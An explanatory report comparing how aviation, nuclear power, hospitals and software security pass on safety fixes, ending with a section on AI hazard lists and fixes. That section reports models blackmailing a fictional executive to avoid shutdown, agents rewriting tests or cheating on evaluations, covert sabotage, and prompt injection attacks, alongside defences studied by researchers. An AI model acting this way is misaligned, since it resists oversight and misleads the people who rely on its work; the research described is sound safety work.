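Not everyone who could have connected the evidence had access to it. Army and civilian helicopter operators did not routinely learn that they had triggered a command in an airliner, and they took no part in the programme that matches pilots' reports with controllers' reports. PSA, the pilots' union and the controllers' union said they had not identified an increased risk of collision. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the NTSB's presentation on safety data,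 Price (2026) adds that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and that successive estimates of the number of encounters conflicted.

Confidentiality explains little of this. It restricted what the NTSB could see after the accident, but the FAA already had the radar data, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. The FAA did not routinely analyse close encounters, though ASIAS could do so within weeks once investigators asked about helicopters at one airport. Better protection for reporters would not have prompted anyone to ask sooner.

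More data might not have been necessary either. According to Price, a group of helicopter operators and tower staff had proposed changes to Route 4, and the FAA did not adopt them. FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed these routes. A former quality specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. The tower's operations manager described its safety culture as "robust". The specialist was one former employee, but the NTSB did conclude that staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

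In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB cited the FAA first in its finding of probable cause. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and the available data, and not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also faulted the helicopter crew's visual separation, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. It listed the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

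The FAA restricted helicopter flights immediately after the accident and removed the relevant part of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks later.

### One national team and one list

The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them that includes their locations. It also wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in a near miss soon enough for them to examine it while the data still exist.

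CAST, now known as USCAST, brought together nearly 100 specialists, who concluded that the separate teams for airlines, private flying, helicopters and drones needed a common structure. According to *Welcome to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team*, the new team joins ASIAS with the teams for airlines, private flying and helicopters. The hazard at Reagan National lay between an airline's operations and those of helicopter operators, so a joint team is better placed to notice a similar one. The military, which flew four-fifths of the helicopter flights on the routes near Reagan National, is not among the bodies named, although the Department of Defense was a member of CAST in 2007.

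The new team's main tool is a shared hazard list, the Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry. A group of analysts will gather data on each proposed issue and present a first assessment, and the national team will then decide on its priority. USAST lists several grounds for treating an issue as systemic, including that current procedures seem inadequate to deal with an anomaly, or that people expect the risk to be high and nobody has yet assessed it for the whole system. The second ground would probably have covered Route 4, because the working group's concerns did not depend on a national ranking. An entry in the registry would have shown the working group's proposal to people outside the tower and the local FAA offices, though they might still have dismissed it if they had looked only at the collision-avoidance commands.

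On 27 January 2026, the day the NTSB met to decide the cause of the collision, the FAA announced a new safety office that will apply one risk management strategy across the agency (FAA, 2026). Previously, separate offices kept their own measures.

Only people with clearance will see the registry, which makes sense because airlines volunteered the material in confidence. The database that the NTSB wants would be open to more people, since radar tracks of close encounters aren't shared in confidence. If the FAA published them, a helicopter operator, a pilots' union or a local reporter could look up a particular runway without first persuading a board to run the search.

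## How do nuclear power, medicine and software security pass on fixes?

American nuclear operators fund a private institute that recommends changes and sends people to check whether each plant has made them. This approach falls between the two used in aviation, where fixes spread either by legal order or by agreement among companies. The operators founded the institute after an accident that closely repeated a near miss at another plant 18 months earlier.

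### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The water in the circuit warmed and expanded, raising the pressure until a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later described the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

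The relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure in the circuit. Operators had no direct gauge of how much water covered the reactor core, so they judged it by the level in this tank. With the valve open, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve on the same pipe, which stopped the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

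The reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. In February 1978 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could well uncover the core, and urged them to send operators clear instructions. Others in the company wondered whether leaving the pumps on might cause a different problem, and 13 months later nobody had settled the question. An NRC official had written a similar warning that January. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had also analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC.

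On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this time close to full power. The level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the second valve. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and part of it melted. If the operators had left the pumps running, the core would have survived even with the valve open. Very little radiation escaped, but early estimates put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.9 billion.

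At Dulles, United had assumed its near miss was one crew's mistake. Here, at least three people in three organisations had understood the hazard, and the fix was a short instruction about when to leave the pumps alone. But nobody in the industry had the job of answering the remaining technical question by a certain date and then writing to every plant.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

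The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member ever since. INPO's directors are mostly chief executives of the member companies. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, or roughly $800,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors, and most of it came from members' dues.

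Plants send INPO accounts of equipment failures and human errors. Its staff screen them for events that could happen elsewhere or form part of a trend, and artificial intelligence now helps by tagging each account with keywords, according to Gallier's (2026) interview with INPO executive Jeff Place, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. INPO then writes reports on the important events, with recommendations for every plant. Reports on the most serious events have traditionally appeared in a numbered series. Report 02-4, for example, was the fourth of 2002. Using these numbers, a plant manager can record what the plant has done about each recommendation, and a visiting inspector can ask about it.

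Part of this is also a treaty obligation. Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the NRC quotes in the 2026 US national report, requires countries to ensure that operating experience is collected, the conclusions are acted on and important lessons are shared with other operators. The treaty does not specify how a country should check whether its plants have acted.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant to examine it, watch its crews handle simulated emergencies and review what it has done about earlier findings. Several members of the team work for other utilities. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 utility employees for short assignments, and they could take any good practice they saw back to their own plants. The plant has to respond to each weakness in writing with a specific commitment, which the next team checks. This final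 step was missing at Dulles, where nobody checked what the controllers were doing.

At the end of the visit, INPO gives the company's chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The ratings are private, but the industry's mutual insurer may read the evaluation reports at INPO's office to judge whether it can insure a member. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers also use INPO's standards when setting premiums. After a poor rating, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to get. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

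Chief executives must also attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but was less sure about two of his coal-fired ones.

### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the best-known explanation of why competing companies accept this. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. A well-run utility could lose its investment because a badly run one was careless, so it had a reason to pay for inspections of other companies' plants. Rees also describes meetings where INPO's president showed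 the assembled executives each plant's rating by name. None of them wanted to rank last in front of colleagues whose businesses their plant was endangering.

The companies had been just as dependent on one another in 1977, when the lesson from Davis-Besse was not passed on. Their common interest was evidently not enough to make them share lessons until an accident made it obvious to the people in charge. Later events at least partly support Rees's premise. Camacho notes that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon nuclear power.

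Rees did not think peer pressure worked by itself. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management privately for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a severe account of its management, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988. INPO's criticism became much harder to ignore once the regulator had closed the plant.

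### Did the institute make reactors safer?

INPO credits the industry's efforts, which it supported, for large improvements between the early 1980s and 2007. The typical reactor had shut down automatically six times a year, but by 2007 most went a full year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents each fell by a factor of seven. Reactors' output rose from 63 per cent of their maximum to more than 91 per cent.

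These figures come from the organisation whose work they are supposed to justify, but shutdowns and output are easy to count and hard to fake. It is harder to tell what caused the change, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and many plants later passed to companies that specialised in running reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked deregulation and the change of ownership to a 10 per cent rise in operating performance, so INPO's work cannot explain all of the extra output. Camacho mentions 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. However, every American operator joined INPO at the start, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

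INPO's generator reviews are a more specific test, though a small one. Main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the unplanned shutdowns they caused rose from about two to five a year across the industry. The most frequent maintenance problems in those years involved supporting equipment, such as cooling systems. INPO began sending specialists to plants in 2004. Three years later, it reported only that the trend had stabilised and might be starting to improve.

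Many of the fixes pay for themselves, which helps them spread. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple automatic shutdown costs about $10 million. At that price, the six shutdowns a year of the early 1980s would cost a single reactor about $60 million annually. Even an executive who cares only about money would want to know how other plants avoid them. The incentive is weaker for a hazard that may not interrupt production until it causes a disaster.

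### Davis-Besse again

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of metal. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held the water in.

This time the industry knew about the hazard. In 1988 the NRC had told all plants of this general type to run programmes against boric acid corrosion, and in August 2001 it asked them to inspect their nozzles for cracks. Davis-Besse's owner negotiated a delay until February 2002. By then the corrosion had probably gone on for at least four years, so if INPO kept to its schedule, at least one of its teams visited while the hole was growing. Despite these warnings, the owner, the NRC and INPO all failed to make sure that somebody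 cleaned the lid and looked at the metal underneath.

INPO's Report 02-4 traced the event to the plant's safety culture. It told every station to discuss the case with its managers, periodically assess its own attitude to safety, and find the cause of any unusual reading it could not readily explain. According to INPO, every US station carried out these recommendations, and INPO teams reviewed the results. In 2003, INPO also began inspecting plants specifically for this kind of leak and corrosion. The inspections were probably the more useful response, because inspectors can detect corrosion more reliably than they can judge a plant's safety culture.

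Fukushima's owner belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, but membership did not prevent the 2011 accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara which found that Japanese nuclear governance before the accident had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Inspectors from other companies can help reduce such overlooking only if the host takes their advice.

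INPO now has trouble getting new companies to join. Of nine firms in a US government programme to start up advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, a developer of small reactors, said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee plants like its own. Developers also want to protect their designs, and INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them. A start-up that has never operated a reactor has little experience to share and did not go through the Three Mile Island accident, but an accident at its own plant could still damage the established companies.

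### Vincristine and the spinal needle

This common interest is much weaker among hospitals, because patients rarely abandon one hospital after an error at another. The cancer drug vincristine shows how this affects the spread of a fix. Doctors inject it into a vein. If someone mistakenly injects it into the fluid around the spine, it destroys nerve tissue and almost always kills the patient over days or weeks. The mistake is easy to make because many leukaemia patients also need a different drug injected into the spinal fluid, sometimes on the same day and from a similar syringe.

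Doctors have known since 1968 that injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spine can kill. In 2000 a British government inquiry into learning from medical errors, *An Organisation with a Memory*, found that spinal injections given in error had killed or paralysed at least 13 patients since 1985. The government promised to end such accidents by the end of 2001. On 4 January 2001 doctors in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old recovering from leukaemia, and he died a month later.

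Hospitals had relied mainly on warning labels, training and rules about who could give the injection. A better fix is to have the pharmacy dilute the drug in a small infusion bag. A doctor giving a spinal injection expects a syringe, and the bag holds far more fluid than anyone would inject into the spine. The bag costs very little, needs no new technology, and works even if the doctor is tired or has not read the label.

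The fix still spread slowly. In July 2007, after a death in Hong Kong, the World Health Organization recommended the bags worldwide and noted that people had reported the error 55 times since 1968. Britain's patient safety agency told hospitals to use them for adults and teenagers in 2008, more than seven years after Jowett's death. In the United States, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a charity, put the bags at the top of its first list of best practices in 2014. Two years later, an alliance of leading cancer centres still saw a need to launch a campaign called "Just Bag It".

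Some of the resistance had a medical reason. Vincristine damages tissue if it leaks from a vein, and many nurses preferred a syringe because they could watch the vein during the few minutes the injection took. The rarity of the accident was probably a greater obstacle. If 5,000 hospitals had one such death a year between them, an average hospital would see one every 5,000 years, and its staff could reasonably believe that their precautions were working. Only someone who collects cases from many hospitals can see that the precautions keep failing.

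### Patient safety organisations

Under a 2005 law, the United States created bodies that could do this. A *patient safety organisation* receives confidential reports from hospitals and other providers, analyses them and sends back advice. The law keeps the material out of most lawsuits, so hospital staff can discuss an error without producing evidence against themselves. A federal agency certifies the organisations, which include companies, professional associations and offshoots of hospital groups. They act as trusted third parties, as NASA does for pilots, but there are dozens of them, and each sees only its own clients' reports. A federal database is supposed to combine the de-identified data.

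In 2019 the US health department's inspector general reported that 59 per cent of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of these hospitals found it valuable, and 80 per cent said that its feedback had helped to prevent harm. These findings are based on the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part, not on counts of injured patients. A patient safety organisation cannot require a hospital to adopt a fix, and it need not visit to check whether the hospital has done so.

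Research on hospital reporting in general is less encouraging. In *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?*, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some evidence that reports lead hospitals to change their procedures, but little evidence that patients fare better as a result. One reason is that staff report so little. In a 2012 study of Medicare patients, the same inspector general found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of harmful events. A hospital that improves its reporting may therefore record more harm even as it becomes safer.

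Researchers can avoid this problem by reading patients' records instead of counting reports. Landrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care*, did this for ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state unusually active in safety programmes. They found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant decline between 2002 and 2007.

Hospitals have done better when a programme supplied a fix and measured the result. In Michigan, intensive care units adopted five precautions against infections from catheters in large veins, such as washing hands and removing unneeded catheters. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit regularly saw its own infection figures. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) reported that the median rate across 103 units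 fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months.

That study had no control group. *Matching Michigan* (Bion and colleagues, 2013), a study of a later English programme, found that infections fell at about the same pace in units that had not yet joined as in those that had, so some of the improvement in Michigan might have happened anyway. Even so, the precautions were well tested, and a hospital that counts infections every month will at least find out if they are not working.

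### From a software flaw to a patch

In software security, the hazard is a flaw in the code and the fix is a *patch*, a piece of replacement code. Software companies can deliver fixes more easily than other industries can, because a copy costs almost nothing and can reach every customer on the same day. But publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can find it by comparing the old code with the new and then attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

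*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* is the usual way of managing this danger. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company confirms it, writes a patch and agrees with the researcher on a date for publishing both. Until then the flaw is under *embargo*, which means that only the people needed to prepare the fix may know about it. If several companies have the same flaw, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them together. Researchers usually set a deadline so that a company cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days for a patch. If the company meets that deadline, the team waits up to 30 more days before publishing the technical details.

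The flaw also gets a *CVE identifier*, consisting of the year and a serial number, from a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. MITRE, the contractor that pools American airlines' safety data, has run the list since 1999. Several hundred companies and other bodies can assign identifiers themselves. The identifier lets a bank in Brazil and a software company in Finland confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Aviation's analysts struggled to do this before they had common categories. The list grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024. It depends heavily on US government money, and in April 2025 officials extended MITRE's contract only when it was about to expire.

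Long embargoes create a different problem, because somebody has to decide who learns of the flaw early. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that could let one program read another's secrets. The companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early. Large cloud companies had been preparing for months, but some smaller ones had heard nothing, and Intel had not told the US government's cyber response team. An embargo protects the public while the flaw stays secret, but if the news gets out early, the organisations that were told are better prepared than everyone else.

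Banking, electric power and other sectors also run *information sharing and analysis centres*, which began to appear in the United States in 1999. A member that detects an attack reports it to the centre, whose staff can remove the member's name and warn the others. Colour labels limit who may receive a warning, from red (only the people directly addressed) to clear (anyone). The centres quickly circulate news of an attack and the first steps to take against it. They seldom write patches, and they generally let members decide whether to install them.

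### How long do known flaws stay open?

Many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch, even for flaws that criminals are already using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of such flaws. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the listed flaws on their systems after a patch became available, and that about 8 per cent were still unfixed after a year. The 2025 edition covered flaws in devices on the edge of company networks, such as the gateways that let employees connect from home. Companies fully fixed only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

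Attackers begin exploiting flaws faster than organisations fix them. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that in 2023 attackers took an average of five days to begin exploiting a flaw after its disclosure. If half the affected systems are still unpatched after 55 days, attackers have about seven weeks in which at least half are vulnerable.

Legal deadlines seem to help. Since 2021 CISA has ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the flaws on its list by set dates, often within two or three weeks. Private companies don't have to follow the list, but many use it to decide what to patch first. Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others. The listed flaws were also more dangerous, so organisations might have fixed them faster anyway. Bitsight's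 times are much longer than Verizon's, probably because the two companies observed different organisations and used different criteria for counting a flaw as fixed.

Equifax, an American credit bureau, shows how an organisation can know about a patch and still fail to install it. In March 2017 the volunteers who maintain Apache Struts, a component of many websites, published a patch for a serious flaw. The government sent a warning the next day, and Equifax told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours. Nobody installed it on one old system for handling customer complaints, and a scan for the flaw missed it. As with the missing plate on the Turkish DC-10, managers believed that somebody had made the change. Attackers got in that May and took the personal data of about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle the resulting claims.

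Kierans and colleagues include a developer's duty to patch among the foundations of liability in cybersecurity. Apache's volunteers had released a patch before the attack. Customers were slow to install it because they did not know that they had the component, feared that an update would break something, or had thousands of other updates waiting. Developers can remove much of this delay if they run the software themselves, because they can then update it for all their customers at once.

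### Who checks, and what follows

It would be hard to inspect every user of a patch the way INPO inspects reactors. INPO covers about a hundred reactors, owned by a few dozen companies whose chief executives can meet in one room. At its 2007 cost per reactor, inspecting 5,000 hospitals would cost about $4 billion a year, and software has many millions of users. The table compares the main US arrangements, including those in aviation.

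| Arrangement | Who receives reports | Who writes the fix | Who checks adoption | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directives | The manufacturer and the FAA | Usually the manufacturer; the FAA makes it compulsory | The airline keeps records, which the FAA can inspect | They may not legally fly the aircraft |
| Voluntary aviation safety enhancements | NASA, airlines and MITRE | Joint teams of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government | The joint team tracks progress | They face pressure from other members, but no penalty |
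| Nuclear operators | INPO, and the NRC for events that the law requires plants to report | INPO recommends; the plant works out the details | INPO's visiting teams | They get a poor rating, may have trouble with insurance and could lose their membership |
| Patient safety organisations | The organisation that the hospital has chosen | The organisation advises; the hospital decides | Usually only the hospital itself | Usually nothing, unless a regulator or a court takes up a later injury |
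| Software security | The software maker, sometimes through a coordinator | The software maker | The customer; CISA for federal civilian agencies | They stay open to attack and may have to pay for a breach; CISA can press an agency but not a private company |

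## Do AI developers face the same hazards, and do fixes carry over?

Any organisation that ran Apache Struts could install the same patch, because they all ran the same code. AI developers each train their own models, and nobody can repair one company's model by copying weights from another's. Whether a fix carries over therefore depends on how similar the models' failures are and which part of the system the fix changes.

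### The lists developers can use

The largest AI hazard list is the AI Risk Repository, which a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains. In *The AI risk repository* (2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues count 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The group began with about 770 risks in August 2024 and released a fourth version in December 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The group sorts the risks by cause and into 24 subject areas.

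The total overstates the number of separate hazards, because the group kept closely to each framework's wording, and frameworks often describe the same problem in different words. Combining them was still worthwhile. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, reported at the launch that even the most thorough framework had missed about 30 per cent of the collected risks. But according to the group's preprint, *The AI risk repository* (2024), the entries do not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how one risk affects another. Nobody could therefore use them to rank hazards as CAST ranks types of accident.

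The same group keeps a catalogue of mitigations. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 of them from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers. Testing and auditing account for 127 and risk management for 125. Only nine concern "model alignment", or getting a model to follow human values and intentions. The rest range from whistleblower protection to carbon accounting, so the catalogue is more useful for compliance than for correcting a model's behaviour. Many mitigations are listed without the risk they are meant to reduce. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises the catalogue for relying only on published frameworks, and adds categories based on what organisations did after real AI incidents.

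MITRE, which also runs the CVE list, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In September 2025 it had 112 techniques and sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, which certifies security specialists, has since counted 170 techniques and sub-techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS*, a page by the security training company CyberDefenders, also gives about 170 for the May 2026 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) names 16 companies that contributed to the latest phase of work. Most are banks, security firms and other users of AI, and Microsoft is the only Frontier Model Forum member among them. ATLAS therefore reflects the concerns of people who deploy AI systems more than what developers see during training.

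MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, publishes a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The first full version, from December 2024, has about 24,000 test prompts across 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, defamation and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. The benchmark grades a model's answers to single questions, so it does not test what an AI agent might do over several hours with access to a computer.

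The shortest list is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. It names four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must assess all four and look for others. Like the aviation categories, these are broad outcomes with many possible causes.

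### Reward hacking in two lists

Developers often train a model by rewarding it when its work passes an automatic check. The model may then learn *reward hacking*, which is passing the check without doing the work. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that its faulty program passes.

In MIT's repository, an incident in which an agent alters tests belongs under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". That heading describes how the model behaves, so it applies whether or not anyone catches the agent. The nearest heading in the EU Code is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An engineer who notices the altered tests can restore them and stop the agent, so one developer might leave the incident out of its loss-of-control assessment. Another might include it because the agent had already ignored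 its instructions.

The event hardly fits the other two lists. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, and this event had no attacker. The Hugging Face breach is also hard to place in ATLAS because OpenAI's agents were the intruders. AILuminate would not detect the altered tests because it never gives a model tests to alter.

### Which entries come with a tested fix?

None of the AI lists is as specific about fixes as the packing robot's hazard record or an airworthiness directive.

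| List | Describes a hazard | Names a mitigation | Records whether the mitigation works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard record under MIL-STD-882E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes | No | No |
| MIT mitigation catalogue | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes, as a type of attack | Yes | No |
| AILuminate | Yes | No | No, but it measures how often a model gives a hazardous answer |
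| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in four broad groups | Leaves the choice largely to the developer | The developer has to assess this itself |

ATLAS comes closest, having given each attack a "maturity" grade since September 2025. The lowest grade, "feasible", is for attacks that have worked only in research. The grade indicates how real an attack is, but not whether the countermeasure listed beside it would stop it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges the same gap. Its file for AI assistants that answer questions about its data asks them to keep mitigations separate from evidence that the mitigations work.

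The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI lists. A manufacturer may build the same robot arm for ten years, so a test result stays valid for a long time. A frontier developer often replaces a model within months, and someone would have to repeat the test on the new model before readers could trust the entry again.

### Do models from different developers fail alike?

In 2025 Anthropic put each of 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

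Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that models across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail when researchers put them in fictional dilemmas. This is good evidence of a shared weakness. But the blackmail scenario left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the results are a poor guide to how often any of these models would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

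Agents also share a vulnerability to *prompt injection*, in which an email or web page contains instructions and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and an attack that worked on one model often worked on others.

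Different models even tend to make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random picks among three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Similar training data and methods probably explain much of this agreement.

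A shared failure can be much worse in one model than in another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, wanted small open models with plenty of room for improvement on ten failures, from flattery to reward hacking. No single model was the best choice for all ten, so they used five models from five developers. A developer warned by a rival therefore has to measure its own model to know how urgent the problem is.

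### Secure settings and filters

Fixes that don't change the model should be the easiest to share. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such fix, a protective system called CaMeL. One model plans the task using only the user's request. A second model reads untrusted emails but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that the rules allow each action before taking it.

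The researchers tried CaMeL with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and did not have to retrain any of them. In their main result, the protected system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected one. Another developer could adopt the design, but would have to write rules for its own tools and accept that some tasks would fail.

Test environments can use similar barriers. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for ways to correct the ten failures, and scored the results partly on hidden test data. They kept this data under a separate user account so that the operating system would block any agent that tried to read it. The precaution was reasonable because Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by taking test answers from a remote server. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating.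 In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the confirmed types of cheating involved reading the hidden data.

A rival developer could copy this arrangement in an afternoon, but it would have to test its own computers to know whether the barrier worked, because they might have another route to the data. It would also need to repeat the test with each more capable model, because a stronger agent may find a gap that a weaker one missed.

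Developers can also put a filter around a model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate thousands of examples, and trained two smaller models on them. One checks users' requests and the other checks the main model's answers. In an automated test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the filters reduced the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden information from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took about 24 per cent more computing power.

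A filter of this kind reads text, so a company can place it in front of any model. Meta's Llama Guard, a downloadable filter based on the MLCommons hazard categories, is a rare case of a shared AI hazard list leading directly to a tool. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy together with the text it judges, so a company can change the policy without retraining the filter. When OpenAI gave it several policies at once, it applied all of them correctly less than half the time.

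However, Anthropic's figures come from its own model and rules. Another company's users may write in other languages or ask about other subjects, so the same filter could block too much or too little. The method for building a filter probably carries over better than any particular filter. Filters also do little about reward hacking, because a test that the model has rewritten contains no forbidden information.

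### Changes to training

The evidence is thinner for fixes that change the model itself. In *deliberative alignment*, developers teach a model written safety rules and train it to reason about them before it acts. Schoen and colleagues used this method to discourage covert actions, such as hiding information from users or sabotaging a task (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

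These reductions are large, but one company trained both models. The trained models also produced more remarks that they were probably being tested, which may account for some of the improvement. If a rival company tried the method, even confirming the result would provide new information.

*Inoculation prompting* is a stranger fix, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions comes to act like a rule-breaker in general, so permitting the cheating may prevent the wider misbehaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that a single line giving this permission reduced the wider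 misbehaviour of an Anthropic model by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still cheated almost every time.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and to small open models from several developers, though often for different faults. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models given the inoculating instruction scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

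In the same study, the researchers also tried training the model on artificial documents implying that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, instead of giving it an instruction. The model adopted this belief, expressing it when questioned directly and maintaining it under hostile prompts and in debate, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment. A developer that heard only a summary of the original fix, such as "convince the model that hacking is acceptable", could easily have chosen the version that fails. To be useful, an entry for this fix would have to include the wording of the instruction and when in training to use it.

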